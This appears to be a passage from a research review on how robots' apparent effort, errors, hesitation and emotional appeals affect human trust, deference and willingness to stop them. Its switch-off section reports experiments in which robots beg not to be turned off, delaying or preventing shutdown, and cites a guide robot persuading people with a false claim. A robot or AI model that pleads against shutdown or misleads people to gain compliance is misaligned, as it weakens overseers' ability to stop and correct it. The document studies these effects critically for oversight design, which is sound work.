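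| Who solved the captchas, as participants understood it | Time played after hard captchas | Time played after easy captchas | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person next door | 85.5 seconds | 78.3 seconds | yes (p = 0.02) |
| An algorithm | 99.1 seconds | 98.1 seconds | no (p = 0.61) |
| The participant | 82.7 seconds | 85.3 seconds | no (p = 0.59) |
| The iCub robot | 83.5 seconds | 74.0 seconds | yes (p = 0.01) |

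Each row comes from 26 people who played up to 20 rounds. People who thought they were playing with iCub continued about 9.5 seconds (13%) longer after it seemed to have worked hard. They became less patient as the session went on, but the effect of its apparent effort didn't shrink.

This is the most direct evidence that a machine's apparent effort changes what people do. It is also evidence that the effect depends on what people believe their partner is, because participants gave a partner they knew was an algorithm almost no extra time when its captchas were hard. Waiting time alone probably doesn't explain the results, since participants waited just as long for the algorithm as for the supposed person.

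However, the robot and the algorithm were tested in separate experiments, one in Budapest and the other at the University of Warwick, with different participants. The effect was significant in only one of them, which doesn't show that the two effects differ. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the difference between them is borderline significant. A stronger test would randomly assign people to a robot or an algorithm within the same experiment.

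Even if the contrast is real, the robot's body may not be the cause. Unlike the algorithm, the robot had a face, hands, a name and a location, and participants had watched it practise. Székely and colleagues say future work should separate such features. They also note that participants saw the robot only in videos, and they expect a robot in the room to have a stronger effect, although the mixed results on physical presence make that far from certain.

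The researchers also used mental rather than physical effort because they suspected that people wouldn't think of a robot's movements as tiring. This makes the result harder to apply to a cleaning robot, whose most visible limits are physical. Even if people see a robot that spends 20 seconds on a puzzle as trying hard, they may see one that spends an hour cleaning a room as merely slow.

People were also more patient with the algorithm overall. They played with it for about 99 seconds per round, longer than they played with the robot even after hard captchas. This comparison is unreliable too, because the samples differed, but it doesn't support the idea that people are generally more patient with a machine that has a body.

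The experiment measured persistence rather than trust, and participants were never asked whether they expected the robot to play well. They risked only a little boredom by continuing. Still, the measure partly resembles an intervention threshold, since participants pressed a button to end the activity and did so later when their partner seemed to have worked harder. But a person supervising a robot may have a strong reason to stop it, such as when it is about to knock someone over, and the game never gave participants such a reason. A ten-second delay in a pointless game may disappear when there is real danger.

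### A robot teacher that slows down

Some of the same researchers also studied effort with a real iCub in the room. In *An adaptive robot teacher boosts a human partner's learning performance* (Vignolo, Powell and colleagues, 2019), the robot taught 21 people sequences of five meaningless movements. If someone failed to copy a sequence, the robot showed it again. It did this more slowly in one half of the session, taking 1.39 times as long, and faster in the other half, taking three-quarters of the original time. The researchers treated slowing down as a sign of effort because the robot seemed to be adapting to its pupil.

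In the first half, people with the slower robot improved by 35 percentage points between attempts, compared with 8 points for those with the faster one. By the second half, there was no reliable difference. People also rated the slower robot more helpful, at 3.14 out of 5 compared with 2.44 for the faster one.

The simplest explanation for the better learning is that slow movements are easier to memorise. Someone learning from a slowed-down video would probably benefit in the same way. Moving slowly isn't obviously harder work for a robot, so "helpful" may just mean the demonstration was easier to follow. A third of the participants noticed no difference between the robot's two teaching styles, although the researchers had told them to expect one.

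In a later study, *A Humanoid Robot's Effortful Adaptation Boosts Partners' Commitment*, Vignolo, Powell and colleagues (2022) reversed the roles and had people teach the robot. They expected people to reciprocate the robot's effort by slowing down and separating their own movements more clearly when repeating a lesson. People did so only if the considerate robot came after the hurried one.

This suggests that people respond to a change in a partner's effort, much as the students who watched the blob responded to its relative speed. People may soon get used to a robot that is always slow, but if a robot slows down on a difficult job, they may think it is making a special effort. A supervisor could also use the slowdown as a sign that the job is difficult and the robot is more likely to fail.

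### Mistakes and hesitation

A machine can also show its limits by making mistakes. Powell and Michael describe an experiment by Mirnig and colleagues in which people favoured robots that made mistakes, apparently because these robots seemed more human. Powell and Michael doubt that this would hold in ordinary life, where a customer in a hurry is likely to be less forgiving than a laboratory volunteer.

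Mistakes could also raise what Law and Scheutz call relation-based trust while lowering performance-based trust. A human-like manner can make people judge a failure more harshly. In an experiment by Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa that Powell and Michael also describe, people thought a robot was more capable if it could hold a conversation. But after a failure, they thought the talking robot was less capable than one that didn't talk, because talking had raised their expectations.

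How a robot responds to its own mistakes may also matter. Székely and colleagues cite work by Hamacher and colleagues in which people were more patient with a robot that reacted unhappily to a mistake and tried to correct it. That patience is reasonable if the robot can correct itself, but an operator can't tell from an unhappy face alone whether the next attempt will succeed.

*Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told participants from the start that a robot was still in training and might make mistakes. Each participant searched for symbols on cubes with the robot, then took a reasoning test in which it recommended an answer before they gave their own. The paper's subtitle gives the result as "Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong". Participants received no feedback on how well they or the robot had done in the test, so they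 had little basis for matching their trust to the robot's accuracy and may have relied on its attentiveness instead.

Hesitation may be more useful than a mistake because it comes before the outcome. People hesitate when they are unsure or when someone else is reaching for the same thing, and engineers have copied these movements. *Dance2Hesitate* (2026) describes a robot arm that hesitated in a pattern taken from recordings of human reaching. Researchers tested whether people could tell this hesitation from an abrupt stop. The paper also describes work by Hough and Schlangen, who found that observers could judge a robot's uncertainty more reliably when the robot was designed to express it through movement.

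A pause with no clear meaning can mislead people. Powell and Michael note that people sometimes think a robot has broken down when it is only recalibrating. An operator who makes this mistake will step in too early, and one who has learned to ignore pauses may step in too late.

*Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) reviews work on how robots communicate uncertainty and finds that most methods use a crude signal, such as a single gesture or a simple sure-or-unsure display. It adds that relatively few researchers have worked out which features of movement make a robot seem more or less unsure. Without that knowledge, designers can't easily make a robot look slightly unsure at a 10% chance of failure and very unsure at 60%. Hesitation would help an operator calibrate their trust if it tracked the real chance of failure, but not if designers added it for charm.

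### Could commitment keep people watching?

Effort could weaken oversight if it makes people reluctant to stop a machine, but Powell and Michael argue that it could also strengthen oversight. They imagine a driver on a long motorway journey whose car controls its own speed so well that she starts to daydream. A child then walks into the road. They suggest that the driver might have kept paying attention if she had felt committed to the task she shared with the car.

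Powell and Michael also worry that people in military or rescue work could endanger themselves or others out of commitment to a robot. Studies of pairs of people suggest that commitment can make someone more willing to go along with a partner's antisocial request, such as putting bugs into a coffee grinder. Operators who feel committed to a robot might be slower to overrule it, though commitment to the job might make them watch more closely. The Snake experiments can't distinguish between the two kinds of commitment, because continuing to play served both.

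When Powell and Michael made the argument, they knew of no research on whether people disengage from robots that work too well, and their case for vigilance was speculative. *True grit?* (Székely, McEllin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later test, but it used a supposed human partner. The researchers ran sessions between seven and nine in the morning, when people are more prone to lapses of attention. Participants watched digits appear on a screen and pressed a key for every digit except 3. The task is dull, and people easily slip into pressing every time. Before each block of 45 digits, a partner in the next room seemed to solve an easy or a hard captcha.

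People often slow down after a mistake on this task, which psychologists take as a sign that they are concentrating again. The researchers predicted that participants would slow down more when their partner had worked hard. Neither of the two preregistered tests showed a significant difference. Only 29 people remained after exclusions, so the study had about a 69% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size.

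A further, unplanned analysis did find more slowing after hard captchas (p < 0.001), and this is the only result in the paper's abstract. The analysis used thousands of individual responses and explained about 0.2% of the variation. It accounted for differences in people's average slowing but not in how much a partner's effort affected them, which can make an effect look more certain than it is. The idea that a partner's effort makes people more vigilant therefore remains largely untested, even between humans. Slowing down after a mistake is also a poor substitute for measuring how many faults a person misses, which is what matters most in supervision.

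## Experiments on following a robot that is wrong

Researchers studying deference to robots often give people a reason to doubt a robot, such as an obvious mistake, and then have it give an instruction. Many people follow the instruction anyway. But few of these experiments include a control in which the same instruction comes from a person, a sign or a loudspeaker, so they rarely show that people follow it because the robot has a body.

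### A fire alarm in an office

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. A hidden researcher drove a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", and each participant followed it to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. For half of them, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled it twice. Once the participant had closed the conference room door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which was now brightly lit and pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had come in by.

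All 26 people in the main comparison followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it get lost. Ubergizmo (2016) reports that 30 people took part. The researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons, and two more stayed in the conference room, so the 26 include only people who left it. Because only 13 people had seen the robot get lost, the true rate of following a faulty robot could still be as low as about 75%.

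Most participants said afterwards that they thought the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody would program it to lead people astray. Wagner, in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, adds that they focused on the robot and that few noticed the exit sign. The researchers suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure" under time pressure, according to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*

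People may have followed the robot for reasons that don't depend on its body. The robot was pointing to a real exit, and the way people had come in was full of smoke, so following it was fairly sensible. Getting lost on the way to a meeting room is only limited evidence that a robot doesn't know where the exits are. The experimenters had also earlier told people to follow the robot, so some may have been deferring to the university that built and labelled it. Wagner reports that participants gave the emergency low scores for realism, and someone who thinks the building is safe loses nothing by following a robot to the wrong door.

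In a few smaller tests, the robot's failure was harder to excuse. In one, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told several people it had broken down, yet some of them still followed it in the emergency. In another, the robot pointed six people towards a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Gizmodo reports that two squeezed past a couch and went in, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the emergency exit. All six later said they wouldn't trust the robot again.

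The best evidence from this experiment that people will follow a plainly wrong robot in an emergency is that some went into the dark room, but only two people did. The two who waited may have been deferring to the robot, or may have been confused and waiting for a human to take charge.

None of these tests had a non-robot control. Schneier (2016), in *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, asked whether people would trust the robot more or less than a man in a hazmat suit or an obviously panicky student. A lit arrow on the wall would be an even more useful comparison, because if people followed it just as often, the robot's body would not be making them more likely to follow.

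The same research group later set off a smoke alarm without warning in a larger physical study. *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 95% of the 112 participants, who took part alone or in groups, followed the robot to a more distant and less familiar exit. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2023) describes the basic procedure, in which the robot made no earlier mistake. It led people to a cubicle, where they read an article until the alarm went off. The study therefore confirms that people readily follow a guide robot, but it didn't test whether they overlook its earlier failures.

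### Simulated fires and crowds

Robinette and colleagues expected people to abandon the faulty robot because that had happened in their simulations. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people recruited online had to find their way out of two virtual mazes under time pressure. Before each maze, they chose whether to use a guide robot. In one experiment they could earn a bonus for a quick exit, and in the other they had to get out in time to survive. When the robot performed badly in the first maze, the share of people who said they trusted it fell by 53%. Those who said they trusted it were much more likely to use it (a correlation of 0.745).

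People may follow a faulty robot because they haven't noticed the fault. In the pilot studies, one robot searched everywhere except the place where the exit was, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes. Another kept driving into a wall near the exit, and people didn't understand that it had failed. The researchers dropped both failures from the main experiments.

The office fire had real smoke, a real alarm and experimenters nearby, as well as a physically present robot, so the robot's presence alone may not explain why the results differed from those of the simulations. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that danger itself may increase overtrust, perhaps because people in risky situations shift responsibility onto the robot. Unclear gestures are a less likely explanation, because Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction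 Research*, reports that people understood a robot's directions about equally well in a simulation, on video and in person.

In a later study, *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner (2019) put 480 people through a simulated office emergency, with 60 in each of eight conditions. The robot either led people all the way to an exit or pointed them towards the next of three robots along the route. In half the conditions, a crowd of animated people ran the other way, and participants could follow them instead. The table gives the share of participants who followed the robot's directions.

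| Situation | One robot leads the way | Several robots point the way |
|---|---|---|
| No crowd, no earlier mistake | 75% | 27% |
| No crowd, earlier mistake | 60% | 19% |
| Crowd runs the other way, no earlier mistake | 45% | 2% |
| Crowd runs the other way, earlier mistake | 12% | 3% |

An earlier mistake reduced the share of people who followed the robot by 33 percentage points when there was a crowd and by 15 points when there wasn't. By a rough calculation, the 15-point drop isn't statistically significant. A mistake seems to matter more when people have another source of guidance. In the office fire, the only other guidance was a sign that few people noticed, so the experiment may have measured how people behave when a robot is their only guide.

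People don't always follow physical robots either. Wagner's 2021 review describes another team's simulated evacuation in which only about 12% of the evacuees followed a real robot. The rates in the smoke alarm studies were 95% and 100%, but the procedures were too different for a direct comparison.

What the robot says can also change how many people follow it. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) added a message to the situation least favourable to the robot, in which it had already made a mistake and a crowd was running the other way. In the earlier experiment, 12% had followed the robot without a message. When it asked people whether they would like to follow it, 22% did. Adding "because I am a robot", which explains nothing, gave 25%, and "because I am an emergency robot" gave 32%. When the robot said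 it knew the closest exit, 44% followed.

Only the last two messages had a significant effect compared with no message. The two exits were equally far away, so the most persuasive message described an advantage that didn't exist. The robot's body was the same in every condition, so the differences came from a line of text. In related simulations that Wagner describes, apologies and promises also restored trust, but only when the robot gave them as the emergency began, not straight after its mistake.

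The group has since built a virtual-reality version that addresses some of the earlier weaknesses. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes a tour of virtual university buildings in which the robot makes two obvious navigation errors before a fire or an active shooter interrupts. The robot tells participants beforehand that they may use any exit, and they practise leading it out of a building. This should reduce the pressure to follow it just because an experimenter seems to expect it. The researchers also plan to test whether appearance matters by comparing a very humanlike robot with one that consists of a pair of arms on a wheeled base. The paper reports no results.

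*Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites overtrust, along with legal and ethical concerns, as a reason for robots to keep out of evacuees' way instead of directing them.

### Odd requests and a locked door

People can comply with a faulty robot even when there is no emergency. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Salem and colleagues invited 40 people to a house where a robot behaved either normally or erratically. It then asked them to do odd things, such as throwing away someone's unopened letters or pouring orange juice into a pot plant. Most people complied even with the erratic robot, although they trusted it less. The kind of request affected compliance more than the robot's behaviour did. People were less willing to do things that couldn't be undone, like pouring the juice, than things that could, like putting the letters in the bin.

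Participants were guests in a research house and had no stake in the plant, so they would have gained little by refusing. They may also have assumed that the researchers had approved the robot's requests. Salem and colleagues didn't test the same requests from a person or a loudspeaker. The book-moving experiment is better evidence that presence matters, because it compared a robot in the room with the same robot on video.

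*Who Should I Believe?* (2025) reports a similar result for a family healthcare robot that contradicts people's memory. Many participants were likely to follow its recommendation even when they suspected a malfunction or outside interference, whether the robot was more or less transparent. The paper suggests mental laziness as one reason. But people know their memories are unreliable, and someone who can't remember whether they took a pill may reasonably listen to a machine that keeps a record.

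In *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Booth and colleagues parked a robot outside a locked student dormitory, where it asked passers-by to let it in. The passers-by didn't know they were in an experiment, so the experimenters' authority can't explain the results. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone let the robot in, compared with 10 of 14 groups. When it carried food and posed as a delivery machine, 16 of 21 people who were alone let it in.

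Wagner notes that the students had recently received a security warning. In interviews afterwards, 15 said they had considered that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway. Some may have mentioned a bomb only because the interviewer brought up security, but even a vague suspicion doesn't seem to have stopped most of them from letting the robot in.

A physical body without a plausible errand got the robot through the door less than a fifth of the time when people were by themselves. Appearing to deliver food made far more difference. Booth and colleagues didn't test whether students would let in a human stranger carrying food, but many probably would. Politeness, or curiosity about what the robot would do next, could therefore explain much of the result without any special trust in robots.

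### Robots that give orders

Two obedience experiments compared a robot with a human. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier and colleagues asked 27 people to rename computer files by hand, a tedious job with no obvious end. When participants tried to stop, either a man in a lab coat or a small humanoid robot told them to continue. Of those instructed by the man, 86% kept going for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% of those instructed by the robot.

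Nearly half the group spent over an hour on pointless work because a toy-sized robot told them to, although they could have left at any time. But people obeyed the human almost twice as much, which makes it hard to argue that they are especially inclined to obey robots. Researchers had also put the robot in charge, so some of its authority came from them.

Grzyb and colleagues (2023), in *Obedience to robot*, found no gap in obedience between a human and a robot experimenter. They adapted Stanley Milgram's experiments from the 1960s, in which an experimenter told people to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. Forty people took part, half with a human experimenter and half with a humanoid robot. In both groups, 90% pressed all ten buttons on the shock generator.

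With 20 people per group, the true rates could differ by nearly 20 percentage points in either direction. Obedience to the human was also so high that the robot could hardly have exceeded it. The task may explain why people obeyed the robot more here than in the file-renaming experiment. Ten button presses are over quickly, whereas 80 minutes of boring work gives people time to question the robot's orders.

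Both experiments compare a robot with a person, and neither tests a machine without a body. They show that a robot can be about as authoritative as a person or considerably less so, but a disembodied voice might have done as well as the robot. Testing this would require a third group that received the same orders from a speaker or a screen.

Giving a robot authority can also make it less persuasive. Wagner's 2021 review recommends that evacuation robots look and act like authority figures, with police-style lights and forceful gestures. Saunderson and Nejat's *Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (2021) reached the opposite conclusion about persuasion. In their experiment, 32 people worked on difficult attention and memory tasks for money, and a social robot tried to persuade them to change their answers. The robot was more persuasive when the researchers introduced it as a peer than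 when they put it in charge. It was also more persuasive when it offered rewards than when it threatened penalties.

Saunderson and Nejat suggest that people may not have accepted the robot as a legitimate authority, or may have felt that it threatened their autonomy. The two recommendations may each be right in their own setting, because someone in a smoky corridor has seconds to choose a direction and may welcome a command, while someone at a desk has their own answer to defend. An operator getting advice from a machine during routine work is usually closer to the person at the desk.

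### Errors that make people warier

*Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, July 2026) found that a robot's mistakes reduced both how much people trusted it and how often they took its advice. Fifty people talked and made decisions with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot that sometimes gave sound advice and sometimes interrupted them or pushed illogical suggestions. For half the participants, Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact, and for the rest it stayed still. The researchers also measured oxytocin, a hormone linked to social bonding, in participants' saliva and tracked activity at the front of the brain with a sensor on the forehead.

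Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) report in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* that errors by both versions of the robot Pepper reduced its influence and people's trust in it. When the expressive version made errors, people's oxytocin rose, and those with higher levels trusted the robot less and took its advice less often. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* also describes more activity in brain regions that people use to reason about other minds. The researchers interpret the rise in oxytocin as a sign of vigilance, as if the robot were a partner who had broken social rules.

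The effect of the errors is better established than the added harm from expressiveness. According to the paper's abstract, expressiveness can make errors "disproportionately damaging to trust", but Ayaz and colleagues describe its main effect as a change in how the brain responded. The link between oxytocin and distrust is a correlation, and further analyses that accounted for session order and timing gave it only weak support. All 50 participants were men, according to the Criminal Law Library Blog's *When Humanlike Robots Make Mistakes*, so the hormone results in particular may not apply to women.

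The main finding agrees with *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), in which McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues pooled experiments from 2011 to mid-2020. Trust was most likely to rise in experiments where people had to rely on a robot without knowing how competent it was, which suggests that the robot's performance is important. However, only one of their two main analyses was statistically significant.

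Differences between the situations may explain why Pepper's mistakes reduced its influence when those of the home robot and the office guide apparently didn't. People had time to weigh Pepper's advice against their own judgement, without the smoke in the hallway that people following the office guide faced. The home robot's request to pour juice into a plant had no right answer, so people had less reason to act on doubts about its competence. Supervisors may therefore be quicker to reject bad advice from a faulty robot than to refuse an odd but seemingly harmless request.

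Both versions of Pepper had the same body and were in the same room, so the study tests the effect of adding lively movement to a robot. It doesn't test whether a program with a body affects people differently from one without. The errors were also easy to notice, because Pepper interrupted people or said something illogical. A robot that politely puts the wrong label on a box breaks no rule of conversation, so its supervisor may not become warier.

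## Experiments on refusing to stop, switch off or harm a robot

A supervisor who notices a robot's mistake must still be willing to stop the robot. Researchers have tested this willingness by asking people to switch off or strike a robot, then recording whether they did it and how long they waited. This behaviour is better evidence about oversight than people's ratings of how sorry they feel for the robot. But the robots in these experiments weren't doing anything dangerous, so hesitating put nobody at risk.

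### Robots that ask to stay on

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) ran the clearest test of a spoken protest, reported in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* Eighty-five people, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot that a hidden experimenter controlled. They planned a week's activities with it and answered its questions, such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about itself with some people and kept strictly to the task with others. The experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they wanted to. The robot begged about half of them not to, saying it was scared that it would stay dark.

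Thirteen of the 43 people who heard this plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. Those who switched it off waited 10.0 seconds on average if they had heard the plea and 4.7 seconds if they had not. Horstmann and colleagues started timing only once the robot had finished speaking, so these figures don't include time spent listening.

The 14 people who left the robot on explained why in writing, and some gave several reasons. Eight felt sorry for it and six didn't want to act against its will. Three pointed out that they had a free choice, two wondered whether it would keep interacting, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the plea. Some of these reasons had nothing to do with the robot's feelings.

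Most of the extra delay came from people who had met the businesslike version of the robot. After the plea, they waited 14.4 seconds on average, against 6.2 seconds for those who had met the chatty version. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the sudden show of emotion clashed with people's impression of a machine that only did its job. The businesslike group had only about 14 people, calculated from the published averages, and their times varied so much that a few long waits could have produced the difference. If the result is right, though, an emotional message might delay people more when it comes from a working robot than from a companion robot.

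People liked the chatty robot more, and those who liked it more reported more stress afterwards. But liking the robot didn't explain how long people waited. Their general attitudes to robots mattered more. People with strongly negative attitudes waited about as long whether or not the robot pleaded, while technology enthusiasts waited longer when it did, perhaps because they were curious about what it would do next.

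Of the 71 people who tried to switch the robot off, 35 needed more than one attempt to work the button, and 11 needed the experimenter's help. In an emergency, an awkward button could easily delay people more than sympathy for the robot does.

Horstmann and colleagues gave people a choice, but a supervisor usually has a duty to stop a machine. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) therefore told 106 students before they began that they must switch Nao off at the end (*Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*). As the students were about to do so, the robot asked them not to and said it was afraid of the dark. Thirty-five of them (33%) didn't switch it off.

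The third of people reported by Őrsi and colleagues includes those who told the experimenter that they didn't know what to do, so it doesn't mean that a third of people will disobey a human to please a robot. The experimenter, who was behind a partition in the same room, assured these people that switching the robot off wouldn't harm it. According to the published procedure, everyone switched it off in the end. A supervisor who gets an unexpected message from a machine and checks with a colleague may be acting sensibly.

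Őrsi and colleagues also had no comparison group with a silent robot. Horstmann and colleagues' result suggests that few people would have left a silent robot on, but people could still have had different reasons for leaving the robot on. Those who felt more tense about the request, or less comfortable with the robot, were more likely to do so, which could reflect confusion as much as pity.

Some students had directed the robot across a board of landscape pictures, some had taken turns guiding it and following its guidance, and the rest had only talked to it. Of those who directed it, 28% left it on, compared with 34% of those who took turns and 36% of those who only talked. These differences could easily be due to chance. However, people who had directed the robot were quicker to reject its request and slower to grant it. Being in charge may make a plea less persuasive, but Őrsi and colleagues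 tested for this pattern after noticing it in their data, and only ten people who had directed the robot left it on.

A protest can also be useful. In 2014, Briggs and Scheutz reported that a humanoid robot's verbal refusals and displays of distress could dissuade people from completing a task. They were interested in robots that might talk an operator out of an unethical command. A delivery robot's warning that it will roll backwards if it stops on a slope gives its supervisor a good reason to hesitate, but a message about fear of the dark doesn't help the supervisor judge whether stopping is safe.

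### Cleverness, stories and movement

The way a robot behaved earlier can affect how readily people switch it off. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues had people play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face. The robot gave either clever or poor suggestions and was either agreeable or pushy. The instructions warned that switching it off would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter told people to switch it off, the robot begged to stay on. Its speech slowed as they turned the dial, much like that of the computer HAL in the film *2001*.

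All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. They took 34.5 seconds on average when it had been clever and agreeable, and 11.8 seconds when it had been neither. Only eight people met the clever, agreeable version, and Bartneck and colleagues advise treating the results with great care. The times run from the instruction until the dial reached the off position, so they include any time spent listening to the robot beg. Because the robot begged in every version, the experiment can't show how much difference the begging made.

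Bartneck and colleagues thought people hesitated because a clever robot seemed more alive. But people may also have hesitated because they were destroying something valuable, as they might before deleting the only copy of good software. The warning about permanent erasure makes this more likely. Stopping a cleaning robot usually erases nothing, so a supervisor would have less reason to delay.

Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) tried to separate sympathy from concern about value in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*. They asked 101 people to watch a Hexbug Nano, a small insect-like toy robot, and then hit it with a mallet. The toy moved around for some people and stayed still for others. Afterwards, they measured each person's empathic concern, a general tendency to feel compassion for others.

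Before picking up the mallet, some participants read a short story about the toy. One version called it Frank and described it as friendly, easily distracted and fond of the colour red. Another gave it no name, but said it had been around the laboratory for months and had behaved oddly since getting out of the building. People hesitated for 3.5 seconds on average if they had read no story, 5.4 seconds after reading about Frank and 6.1 seconds after reading about the nameless toy, so a story evidently had an effect even without a name or a personality.

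These two overall differences are only just significant, and only because Darling and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which in this case tested only for longer hesitation, not shorter. The effect of the story was clearer for the motionless toy, where hesitation averaged 6.5 seconds with a story and 2.6 without. For the moving toy, the averages were 5.1 and 4.4 seconds, and the difference wasn't significant.

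Movement alone had no reliable effect. Across all the stories, people hesitated for 4.8 seconds if the toy had moved and 5.1 seconds if it hadn't. Darling and colleagues suggest that some people may have disliked its insect-like movement, or that its simple movements may not have matched what the stories led them to expect. The result doesn't rule out sympathy for a robot that moves differently, such as one that seems to search a room or struggle with an obstacle.

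People with above-average empathic concern hesitated for 6.4 seconds, compared with 3.6 seconds for the rest. This is some of the best evidence that sympathy contributes to such delays, because concern for expensive equipment wouldn't obviously be stronger in compassionate people. But it is a correlation, and compassionate people may have been more uneasy when an experimenter handed them a mallet.

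None of these switch-off or striking experiments varied whether the robot was in the room. In 2015, Seo and colleagues compared the empathy people reported for a physical and a simulated robot when something bad happened to it. They did not measure willingness to stop a robot. Their results suggested that people may empathise more with the physical robot, although Darling and colleagues cite the study as finding the opposite, apparently by mistake. Pooled comparisons have also found no reliable effect of physical presence on most other reactions, so people who empathise more with a physical robot may not treat it differently.

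### Switching off an industrial arm

Nao, iCat and a toy called Frank are very different from most machines that people supervise. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) used an industrial robot arm with no face or voice. Forty students sorted screws for about two minutes while the arm leaned over and moved as if watching them. The researcher told them the arm was collecting data to learn the task, then asked them to switch it off to prevent overheating.

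For half the students, all the motors lost power at once and the arm collapsed, as such arms normally do. Seventeen of these 20 students described the movement in negative terms, mostly related to death. For the other half, the arm slowly folded into itself before the power went off. Three of these 20 described the movement negatively, and the other 17 said things like "It was going to sleep".

Oberlender and Erel conclude that every participant anthropomorphised the arm. This seems too strong, because their examples include people who said it returned to its place or seemed to have broken down, which are ordinary ways to talk about a machine. The arm had greeted the students with a nod, and its movements were meant to make it look interested in their work, so a welding arm that ignored everyone might attract much less sympathy.

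The students used these words after switching the arm off, and the experiment didn't measure hesitation. Someone who says a robot "died" could still switch it off just as quickly next time. An unpleasant collapse might make people more reluctant, but Oberlender and Erel didn't test repeated shutdowns.

The gentler shutdown may have mixed effects on supervision. It could remove an unpleasant consequence of pressing the button, but it also made people rate the arm as more lifelike and intelligent, and perhaps slightly more likeable. A slow folding movement would also be unsuitable for an emergency stop, which has to be immediate.

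### Which of these features a working robot has

Cleaning and delivery robots share some of the features in these experiments, but usually not the one with the largest effect on switching off.

| Feature | Evidence from the experiments | Would a cleaning or delivery robot have it? |
|---|---|---|
| A spoken plea | 30% left the robot on, compared with 2% when it was silent (Horstmann and colleagues) | Only if designers added it |
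| Clever and agreeable behaviour | Longer delay, but everyone switched the robot off (Bartneck and colleagues) | Possibly, if it talks or makes suggestions |
| A backstory | Longer hesitation, mainly for a motionless toy (Darling and colleagues) | Not at first, but it could acquire one |
| Movement | No reliable effect on its own (Darling and colleagues) | Yes |
| Physical presence | Possibly more reported empathy (Seo and colleagues); no test of switching off | Yes for people on site, no for remote operators |

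A new cleaning robot that works silently would therefore have movement and physical presence, but their effects on people's hesitation are weak or untested. Designers can avoid emotional pleas by writing messages such as "Stopping now; the brush is still wet" instead of "Please let me finish". They have less control over backstories, because staff can name a robot, as the bomb disposal unit did with Sgt. Talon, and tell each other stories about it, such as the day it got stuck in the lift.

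None of the switch-off experiments tested the effect of limits that robots share with people. A cleaner might hesitate more to interrupt a robot that has spent 50 minutes on a room than one that has spent two minutes. Researchers could test this by having the robot make the same mistake at different points in the job and timing how long people take to press stop.

### How far sympathy goes

People often feel uneasy about harming a robot and do it anyway. Horstmann and colleagues describe a version of Milgram's experiments in which the victim was a robot. All the participants followed instructions up to the maximum of 450 volts, although they showed compassion for the robot and discomfort with the task. In the corresponding experiment with a human victim, 40% went that far.

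In *To kill a mockingbird robot* (2007), Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues asked people to destroy a small robot with a hammer. Horstmann and colleagues report that everyone did so and that most giggled or laughed as they hit it, which may have been a release of tension. Oberlender and Erel report that people felt guilt and shame after destroying a robot that had seemed smart. They also cite an experiment by Wieringa and colleagues in which people felt guiltier after destroying a robot than after destroying an object that didn't respond to them. These feelings didn't keep people from following a single instruction to destroy a robot, but they could affect someone who has to stop robots every day.

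A much larger body of research also suggests that people show less concern for machines than for humans. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 162 studies that compared people's responses to a machine and to a human partner who performed equally well. The machines included chatbots and virtual characters as well as robots.

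People behaved less prosocially towards machines than towards humans, for example by sharing less money with them in economic games. The difference averaged 0.65 standard deviations across nine studies, with fairly consistent results. Moral engagement, which covers moral acts, intentions and feelings of guilt, was 0.38 standard deviations lower across eight studies. But trusting behaviour, such as relying on a partner under uncertainty, was almost identical towards machines and humans. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations across 18 studies, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.12.

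People therefore seem willing to rely on a machine about as much as on a person, but care about it less. So if supervisors are too lenient towards machines in general, the reason is more likely to be excessive reliance than pity.

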